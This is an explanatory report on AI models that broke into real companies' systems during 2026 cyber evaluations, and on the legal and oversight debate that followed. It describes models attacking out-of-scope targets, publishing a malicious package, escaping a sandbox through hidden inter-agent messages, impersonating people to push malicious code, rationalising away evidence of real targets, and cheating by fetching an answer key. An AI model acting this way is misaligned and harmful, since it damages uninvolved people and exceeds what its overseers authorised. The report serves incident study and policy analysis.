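# Who answers when an AI model under test hacks a real company? The regulatory gap seen in August 2026

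## What happened in the tests, and which companies were reached?

Between January and the summer of 2026, AI models taking hacking tests broke into the systems of real companies. The test networks should have been isolated but were connected to the internet, and a few of the models, stuck on an exercise or looking for a way to solve it, used that connection to attack systems unrelated to the test. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. One contractor, Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the United States, had built all of the test networks. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the top AI labs trusted Irregular to evaluate their most advanced systems.

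Most of the break-ins were technically simple. The models got in through weak passwords, well-known flaws and credentials left in public view. The break-ins were new because no person had picked the victims. In a letter to Meta dated 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called them the first publicly confirmed cases of leading AI models launching unauthorised attacks on real people and companies by themselves.

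### How the tests work

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Before releasing a model, AI developers run these tests to learn what an attacker could do with it and which safeguards it needs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began in February 2025 with 40 exercises and has added harder ones as its models improved.

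Those 40 and the tests that went wrong in 2026 were all capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator sets up a practice target, usually the computers of an invented company, and hides a piece of text on it, called the flag. The model receives a fictional scenario and an objective, and must break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. It works alone, issuing commands and reading the results. The runs in which Anthropic's models reached outside companies each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The tests take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Isolation matters more here than in most tests because the model has instructions to attack something.

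A released model also comes with cyber safeguards, the filters and monitoring that block hacking. Developers often switch these off for a cyber evaluation because the test would otherwise largely measure the filters. They want to know what the model itself can do, which OpenAI (2026) calls its "underlying capability". Anthropic's models did keep their ordinary safety training in these tests, although the company sometimes tests versions without it. Anthropic conceded that testing without the cyber safeguards is safe only if the containment holds, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what the models did.

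Developers could build every exercise themselves, but they hire outsiders partly because contractors bring scenarios that their own staff would not have thought of, and partly because an independent assessment is more credible than a company's judgment of its own product. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulations across several models, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. The paper also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet.

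The tests therefore involved three parties. The developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove. A third-party evaluator, here Irregular, designs the scenario and builds the network. The affected company is an outside organisation whose real systems the model entered, and which had no part in the test. The split of work between developer and evaluator varied. For its models, Anthropic supplied the prompt and the test software, and Irregular built the environment. OpenAI described Irregular as the party running the tests.

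### The incidents in Irregular's networks

The developers have disclosed seven incidents or groups of incidents from these networks.

| Developer and model | Date of the test | What the model reached, and the known harm | How it came to light | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target: access to several hundred rows of production data, changes to records, deletion of a user account | Anthropic's search of its test records, July | 30 July |
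| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | Malicious package on a public software registry, run on 15 real systems; entry to one security company's database | Same search | 30 July |
| Anthropic, internal research model | April 2026 or later | Scan of about 9,000 targets; entry to one company's systems | Same search | 30 July |
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | An outside party's machine: administrator access, changes to settings, access to one person's personal information | Further search, August | By 10 September |
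| OpenAI, model not named | Not stated | A website with the fictional target's name; no known effect beyond the site's own data | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Not stated | One undisclosed company; changes to its internal systems, which Meta has not confirmed | Notice from Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Google, Gemini | May 2026 | Three companies' systems | Notice from Irregular, late July | 18 September |

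On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations for similar incidents. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding the first suspicious records, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It eventually reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into a real company's systems, four of them at the same company. Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected companies on 27 July. The two companies it managed to reach at first had noticed nothing.

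In all of Anthropic's cases, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

In Anthropic's July assessment, the case with the most serious effects happened because a fictional company shared its name with a real one. Irregular had designed a scenario about a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database, which holds a business's live records. Its engineers normally check that no real business uses the name they invent, but this time they missed a little-known domain. Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the intended target without finding the flag. In four separate runs, it then came across the real company online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

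In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added to its July account that the model had also downloaded users' email addresses, pulled chat histories, modified records and deleted a user account in the most aggressive of the four runs, which ended when the company's server stopped responding. These additions matter for judging the damage, because readers of the July post would have thought the model had only accessed data, when it had also changed and deleted data belonging to people who did not know about the test.

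Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, to get at its fictional target. The registry's security systems took the package down in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to examine them. One company's scanner leaked its access credentials in the process. The model had not set out to attack this company, but it used the credentials to enter the company's live database.

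The third July case involved an unreleased Anthropic research model. Its assigned target was set to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down during the exercise. While searching for it, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic first wrote in its September assessment that the model had penetrated several systems, then corrected this on 10 September to say that it had tried several and got into one.

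A fourth incident surfaced in August, while Anthropic was assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The July search had missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried to end the exercise but could not because Anthropic's test software was also misconfigured. It tried seven more times. Between these attempts, it found an outside party's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing allowance. Muncaster (2026) reported the case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* on 10 September, about eight months after it happened.

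Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's own models caused no other incidents this serious, though most of the review was automated. No other developer has described a search on this scale.

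OpenAI learned of its case on 29 July from the contractor, Irregular, which Anthropic had alerted two days earlier. The case followed the same pattern as the one involving Opus 4.7. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI reported that Irregular, whose audit was still under way, had found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI did not name the model or give the date of the test.

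Meta has disclosed the least. On 5 August it confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by the testing partner (Reuters, 2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, and the hacked company remains unnamed. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery pointed out that Meta had not confirmed these changes or published a full incident report. The claim is plausible, given what Opus 4.7 did in a similar situation, but it rests on one anonymous source.

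Google was the last developer to disclose its case. On 18 September it confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, again during a capture-the-flag exercise in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found credentials in a public repository that opened other protected systems. The article also reports that the model stopped as soon as it had identified the companies as real. Google has contacted all three. Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July, so the public heard about Google's case about seven weeks after Google did.

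#### One fault, and how many companies?

Irregular has insisted that the incidents were all one problem. When only three developers had come forward, its spokesperson spoke of "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). After Google's announcement, Irregular extended this claim to all four (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Constantin concluded that the affair was more a matter of the management of one supplier than of four laboratories losing control of four models.

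The description is right about the open connection. Irregular's further statement in August, that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, fits the incidents less well. Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and the January one involved another challenge in the same environment. The models also reached the internet by different routes. Opus 4.7 had direct access from the machine it worked on, Mythos 5 used credentials it had found during the exercise, and the research model went through its target machines, which were online when its own machine was not. The coincidence of names explains the attack on one real domain, but not the poisoned package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

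The companies also disagree about whose mistake the internet connection was. Meta's spokesperson attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its partner and listed checks that either side could have made: testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had never fully aligned on procedures, and that evaluations of this type usually did have internet access. If that is correct, the fault lay at least partly in how the tests were specified, not only in how they were set up. One side may have assumed a closed network while the other supplied its usual open one. The source is anonymous, but this account fits Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" better than Meta's version.

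By the developers' own figures, the models entered nine companies: four for Anthropic, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Some of these are very probably the same company. Irregular wrote that several of its customers' models had targeted the one real domain whose name it had accidentally used, and Opus 4.7 found accounts on its victim's system, with names like "ctf", that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left. So one small business may have had several developers' models inside its systems at different times. But the count of nine excludes the other systems that ran the Mythos 5 package. As The Record noted, Irregular's August account used words like "several" and "a handful" and gave no total.

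The incidents were rare. Irregular put them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic had six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The low rate helps explain why nobody noticed. The attacks on real systems also usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and an alarm for suspicious activity would have gone off constantly because the tests themselves involve hacking. Still, the low rate is not very reassuring, because evaluators run thousands of simulations for each release.

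### Breaking out of a sandbox, and walking out of one

Two other cases from the same weeks are often listed with Irregular's incidents, though Irregular was not involved in either. Both are containment failures in the broad sense that a model under test reached systems outside the test. They differ from Irregular's incidents, and from each other, in how the model came to have internet access.

#### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

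In the Hugging Face case, the models broke out of a sandbox. OpenAI was running the test itself, without an outside evaluator. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. Irregular's networks, by contrast, lacked the barrier that everyone assumed was there. Anthropic drew the same distinction between its cases and OpenAI's, saying that its own models had left by "an open path". That is fair, although the path was not always completely open, as the credentials that Mythos 5 used show.

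The breakout was also far bigger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May, when AI agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) first left messages for one another in the package service and then found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. The people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not understand what it meant. They closed some gaps, rebuilt the service and let the cyber evaluations resume. By 8 July the agents were communicating and online again. The main intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

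An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since been released, played a smaller part. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, studied the week of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 that had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for other systems. They also used four accounts on four other services and got into a customer's application hosted on Modal, a cloud platform. In Anthropic's incidents, no run involved more than one copy of a model.

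In this case the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. It stopped the intruder and announced the incident on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's own alarms went off on 19 July, its investigators connected the activity to its models on 20 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini reported that for about a week OpenAI had not known it was the source.

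#### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In the other case, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber safeguards to be switched off. The models had permission to use the internet to prepare, but not to attack anything on it.

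AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 of what AISI calls unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online identities to press one of the project's volunteers to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found limited real-world effects and no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

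The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, against fewer than one in 10,000 simulations at Irregular. The two rates are not directly comparable. Agents on AISI's network had an internet connection from the start and did not have to find one by chance. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI stressed that most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, as OpenAI noted, but it gave no rules for using the open internet.

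Detection was quicker than in the other cases, though still after the fact. On 28 July AISI's security staff saw unusual data leaving a test machine and shut down all the runs within about an hour. They had no real-time monitoring of the tests.

#### Later reports

More cases of varying seriousness have followed, and some are hardly comparable to the earlier ones. When the testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3, the model fetched the answer key from the public site GitHub. ComplexDiscovery explained that this was cheating but not an escape. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's search of 481 million records unless the great majority of the incidents were minor or unconfirmed.

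Three events in October more closely resemble those of the summer. During a test by a different evaluator, Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. By then, Irregular had repaired its networks.

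## What gap did commentators say the incidents exposed?

Within a week of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, commentators were arguing that a hack like this exposed a gap in the law. They said that rules on AI apply to developers and their products, and rules on hacking apply to people, so neither clearly covers a model that attacks a company without being told to. Helen Toner, who runs a security-policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, called the gap a "huge blind spot in AI policy" in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). The argument spread as Anthropic and Meta made their own disclosures. Some commentators meant that no law applied, while others meant only that no court had yet decided how the law applies.

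### A break-in with nobody to charge

Most accounts of the gap begin by supposing that a person had done the same thing. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), wrote that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made the same comparison for criminal law in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. It wrote that the main US hacking statute would probably cover the reported actions if a human had performed them, but that no individual operator had directed them.

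The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own*, from 3 August, is the fullest short statement of the argument. Computer-misuse laws assume a human intruder who acts with intent. The developer might be liable under product-liability or negligence law, but only if a court accepts that the agent is a defective product or that its behaviour was a foreseeable risk. Courts have settled neither point. The headline says that the law "has no idea who to blame", but the article is more cautious. It concedes that somebody set a goal and deployed a system to reach it, and that automation does not erase this human decision. The hard part, it argues, is getting a court to enforce liability for that decision.

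In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, Laurie Voss (2026), a software developer who says the essay is not legal advice, considers several ways to assign responsibility. Prosecutors could charge the model, but only if the law first made it a person. They could blame whoever gave it the task, as they would blame someone who orders a dog to attack, but the dog's owner wants the attack, and nobody at OpenAI wanted this one. Employers answer for their staff, but a model is not an employee. Voss is unhappy with this result, writing that if a programmer tells a bot to make as much money as possible and it robs a bank, somebody must have committed a crime. Voss sees this as a reason for new law, though a sceptic could argue that one of the existing routes covers more cases than Voss thinks.

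Hugging Face was the best-known victim. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, decided not to sue but told CBS that policymakers should think about the legal framework for this kind of risk.

### Rules written for other dangers

The argument also concerns the rules for AI companies. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex on 7 August, Whitford (2026) wrote that US lawmakers had to work out how to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. If legislators write AI rules with catastrophes in mind, a break-in at one small company falls below the threshold.

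Other commentators pointed to timing. According to Voss's summary, Weil observed that most AI regulation takes effect when a product launches, and the Hugging Face attack involved no launched product. In October, Toh (2026) argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The Californian broadcaster KQED noted that no law then in force required AI developers to disclose such failures publicly, although California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. At an event on 24 August, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate (LawAI, 2026).

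GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* complained that Britain had no regulatory framework on the horizon, although four British regulators had published a warning about AI agents in March. The editorial is right that no AI bill was before Parliament, but its account of the incidents is imprecise. The regulators warned about agents that might secretly collude, for instance in financial trading. That resembles the OpenAI incident, in which agents left notes for one another, but not the Anthropic incidents, in which each model worked alone. The editorial also says two models worked together to plant malicious code, but AISI attributed this to a single agent.

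Much of this commentary concerned the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI ran the test itself. The Next Web's article mentions Anthropic's three cases but not the contractor, Irregular. Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" fits the contractor's role better. Crawford, an AI researcher quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *‘Going rogue’*, used it earlier in the year to describe a shell game in which designer, deployer, client and user can each say that nobody yet knows who is responsible. Meta and Anthropic gave different accounts of whose mistake the open connection was.

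In September, *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) extended the argument to intellectual property, because the agents had downloaded private code. On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still described essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

### The Carnegie paper

On 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a similar argument about Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak's *When AI Agents Attack* (2026). They wrote that Europe's problem was "not regulatory volume but regulatory fit". The EU had designed its rules for human operators and static software, while AI agents choose their own steps and work at machine speed inside systems that trust them.

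Their reasoning starts with how an agent works. A language model makes a plan, picks a tool, acts, checks the result and decides what to do next, so it can take dozens of actions in a row without a human. Its training rewards it for completing the task by any available route, and it may ignore the purpose of a restriction that stands in the way. As a result, attackers can leave decisions to software, one person can run thousands of agents at once, and an outsider can redirect someone else's agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page it reads.

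Csernatoni and Pawlak supported this with cases from the preceding months. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for a hacking campaign, and that Claude had done an estimated 80–90 percent of the work unaided. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let its Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings meant to prevent this. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million accounts, which made it hard to tell who was responsible for what.

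Csernatoni and Pawlak then compared the EU's rules with these cases. The AI Act has no separate category for agents and exempts military and national-security systems. The EU's 2026 package of cybersecurity measures deals mainly with insecure components, foreign suppliers and attacks from outside. Products are certified when they enter the market, but an agent that passes today may behave differently next month, with new tools or in a new setting. Csernatoni and Pawlak thought these rules focus too much on developers and too little on the organisations that deploy agents.

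The paper proposed live monitoring, logs of agents' actions, firm limits on what agents may access, and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. Organisations would report autonomous failures through shared channels coordinated by the EU's cybersecurity agency. High-risk deployments would need a documented risk assessment and political approval. Much of the paper deals with a separate worry, Europe's dependence on American models and on the US government's decisions about them.

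Before the incidents, Csernatoni and Pawlak had noted the view among independent evaluators that tests of the most capable models should move to hardened, actively monitored environments. The tests at both Irregular and AISI lacked live monitoring. But the paper's main cases involve either a hostile person or a fault in a product already in use, not a test. Shifting emphasis from developers to deployers also helps less when the developer and its contractor run the model. The paper therefore makes a good case that EU rules fit agents badly in general, but a weaker one about tests before release.

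### The case that existing law is enough

The opposing side agrees that a model is not a legal person, but concludes that responsibility therefore stays with the company. In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, Anna Collard, an adviser at the security company KnowBe4, pointed out that an agent cannot appear in court or hold a legal duty. The organisation running it decided what it could access, which tools it had and what restrictions applied. Collard accepted that intent is a difficulty in criminal law, but thought it more useful to ask whether the company knew what the agent could do, whether it could have foreseen that the agent would overstep, and whether it took reasonable precautions. On this view, a "misconfiguration" could be evidence that the company had breached its duty.

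Legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law assigns responsibility to the people or companies on whose behalf they act, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, drew a comparison with a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Nelson said the owner is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting it, because the owner knew what it could do, but hesitated to say that the comparison applied to the models.

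Courts would mostly rely on ordinary negligence law, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable precautions against harm it could have foreseen. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that a victim could sue several companies over one incident, and that those companies could then claim against each other, much as a shop sued over a faulty product can pursue the manufacturer. Courts are therefore already familiar with cases that involve a contractor in the middle. A judge also would not need to understand how a model works internally. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone when a self-driving car runs a red light.

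Some of the same experts also see limits to negligence law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to require proof of carelessness, but the standards for careful AI testing are still forming. He said proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". That helps future victims more than those of the Irregular tests. No developer had disclosed a case of this kind in April, when the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic announced in July occurred, or in May, when Google's did. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* warns that, under English law, breach, causation and foreseeability may all be hard to prove against an autonomous system.

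A narrower objection is that the Irregular cases were one supplier's error. Experts in *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, said of Anthropic's case that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed thought phrases like "going rogue" let the companies off too easily. On this view, companies need to manage contractors better, and the law has long dealt with careless contractors.

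Seth overstates the case, since Anthropic's prompt described a simulation and nobody told the models to enter a real company. One supplier's error also cannot explain OpenAI's breakout or the AISI tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as the same, because they had different causes and would need different remedies. But it thought all three had moved AI risk into "a familiar legal posture", in which an actor under somebody's authority takes action against an outsider who has no contract with anyone involved.

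### Five claims in one

The view that the incidents exposed a gap includes at least five claims, each of which can be true while the others are false. For example, a company might owe damages without having committed a crime, or commit a crime that no law required it to report. The first claim depends on the mental element of a crime, which is the state of mind the crime requires, such as intent or recklessness.

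| Claim | What those who see a gap would have to show | What their opponents would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| No crime fits | Every relevant offence needs a mental element that nobody at the developer or the evaluator had | An offence that covers reckless testing, or a person who knew enough to commit one |
| No one clearly owes compensation | An affected company could not tell whom to sue, or whether it had a good case | Established rules that make at least one party liable on these facts |
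| No one had to report | The incidents fell outside every reporting law, or below its threshold | A law in force at the time that covered harm done during a test |
| No one oversees the evaluator | No authority can inspect or penalise a company like Irregular for the way it runs tests | An authority with that power, or contracts that achieve the same |
| No one had to approve the test beforehand | No law required permission for a hacking test with the cyber safeguards off | Such a law, or good reasons to rely on liability afterwards |

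Former US Justice Department officials disagree about the first claim. Michael Zweiback told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended any of this. Both considered the company's state of mind, and neither proposed charging the model.

The word "clearly" makes the second claim easier to defend, because uncertainty alone would make it true. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* calls liability for the Hugging Face attack straightforward because the agents came from a known company, and expects problems when the agents' source is unknown. The developers in the Irregular cases are also known, but an affected company would still have to work out how to divide the blame between developer and contractor.

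Negligence law and the argument that a model is its owner's tool are mainly relevant to these first two claims. A court can award damages after a break-in, but that does not require a company to report the break-in to the government or give officials the right to inspect Irregular's networks. Anyone who thinks existing law is enough therefore needs a separate answer to Arnold's complaint about voluntary reports. Likewise, the lack of a duty to report would not prove that the affected companies had no remedy.

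The fifth claim could be true without describing a defect, because companies do many risky things without asking permission and pay if they cause harm. Those who want prior approval would have to show that paying afterwards is not enough for hacking tests, either because the damage could be too great or because the victims, like the first two companies Anthropic reached, may never notice it.

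## Did the models act on their own, or did the test fail?

If the open internet connection explains the break-ins, the blame falls mainly on the people who built and checked the test networks, at Irregular and at the developers. If the models' own choices explain them, more of the blame falls on the developer, which trained the model and decided to test it without cyber safeguards. Properly isolating the network would be enough to prevent a repeat in the first case, but a model that makes bad choices could also make them on other jobs that give it internet access. Anthropic leaned towards the first explanation in July, but by September it had decided that its models had behaved worse than it first thought.

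### The July explanation

On 30 July Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. On this account, the models assumed that whatever they could reach was part of the exercise, because the prompt had ruled out internet access. Seeing a realistic company website would not have changed that assumption, since practice networks often contain realistic details. The models had also been told to attack somebody's system, and they pursued only the flag.

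Irregular likewise denied that any model had escaped from a sandbox, and Google described its case as one of "mistaken identity". That phrase fairly describes cases where a fictional company shared its name with a real one, but not Mythos 5's publication of a malicious package. Anthropic had already reported in July that Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. The model then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them.

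Some commentators kept to the July explanation after Anthropic had revised it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argued that the problem was the supply chain for evaluations. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had lumped together incidents that had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. Both points are sound, but a shared contractor explains only why the models could reach the internet, not why they responded to that access in very different ways.

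### What Anthropic found in September

Anthropic based its July view largely on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before each action. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. By then, the company had searched some 481 million records and run experiments on the three incidents it disclosed in July.

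The most informative experiments used a method called resampling. Researchers cut off the record of an incident just before a harmful action, changed some of the evidence in it, and let the model continue many times. They counted how often it still took the action. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems, so the experiments affected no real ones. Resampling can test whether a model's stated reasons drive its behaviour. If a model attacks only because it thinks its target is fake, signs that the target is real should make it stop.

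| Model and moment | What the researchers changed | Reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the malicious package | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Added technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to upload the package |
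| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added a registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Made the company look fictional | 100% |
| | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

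The measures differ between models, so the percentages can be compared only within each model. Anthropic concluded from these and other experiments that its models had two faults. It calls the first biased reasoning, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing. The second is recklessness, meaning that the model keeps trying to finish its task even when this could cause harm.

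#### Mythos 5

In July, Anthropic identified Opus 4.7 as the only model that kept attacking after it recognised that a system was real. By September, Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, whose behaviour had seemed excusable because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

To test the excuse, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the replies it had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 percent of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the task it mostly explained it away or ignored the question.

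The researchers also paused the record at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. As many as 88 percent of its answers acknowledged this possibility soon after it had decided on the malicious package, but almost none did by the time it published the package. The model admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13 percent otherwise. When it admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission 56 percent of the time, and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7 percent of the time.

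Part of the explanation may be what Anthropic calls momentum. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

Whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation remains unclear. Anthropic used tools that turn a model's internal activity into short text descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. But these tools sometimes produce made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result weak evidence. Anthropic did not find that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

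#### The internal research model

The research model took more care. After its target shut down, it spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. Its reasoning was biased toward that conclusion. It counted 31 percent of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy of the model, shown the same items one at a time, counted 66 percent. When researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

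In July Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because this model had stopped once it recognised a real company. In the reruns, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original stop looks like luck. If the model had kept the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, half of the runs would have ended within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

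Another result supports those who blame the test. Researchers changed the instructions so that the model could abandon a broken exercise without penalty. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The original test did not offer this option, although the task had become impossible.

#### Opus 4.7

When asked during the attack whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 said yes 89 percent of the time, but it also said 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to be there. It tended to assume that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. When researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. It raised the question unprompted in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

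So Opus 4.7 changed its behavior when it saw signs that it had no permission, but not when it saw signs that the company was real. A prompt that listed the permitted systems would probably have prevented much of this attack. Anthropic wrote the prompt, so Irregular is not responsible for this failure of test design.

Anthropic has studied the fourth incident, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6, less closely. That model never called its surroundings simulated. It treated the machines it found as part of the exercise, and it considered in only about 1 percent of its reasoning that they might belong to an unrelated party. Anthropic worries less about this case because the model repeatedly tried to quit.

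### Would a different model have done the same?

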